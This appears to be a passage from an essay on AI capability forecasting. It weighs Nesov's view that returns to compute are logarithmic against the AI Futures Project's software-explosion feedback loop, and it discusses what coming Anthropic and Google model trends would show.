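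Nesov thinks returns to resources are logarithmic. If so, a straight line on a capability index will flatten when resource growth slows, and doubling the line's slope requires squaring the factor by which resources grow each year. For example, a developer whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need it to grow a hundredfold a year. On this view, a company can speed up for a while by moving chips from one stage of training to another or by adopting reasoning training, but it cannot keep finding such large increases.

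A feedback loop is possible even with logarithmic returns, because the resource could be effective compute, which AI research can increase without new chips. In the simple model of a software explosion, each doubling of software takes less time than the last when the returns to research exceed 1, so even a score that rises by a fixed amount per doubling would accelerate. Nesov and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree about how scores depend on resources and still disagree about how quickly AI can multiply those resources.

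Their forecasts also concern different dates. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over research in 2027, before Nesov expects financial limits to slow compute growth. Until that slowdown, a continued straight line will be ambiguous, because growing compute could explain it. A second clear rise in Anthropic's slope, with compute growing no faster than before, would be much harder to attribute to a late start on reasoning training. Google's next few models will show whether Argon was a single jump above the old line or the start of a steeper one.
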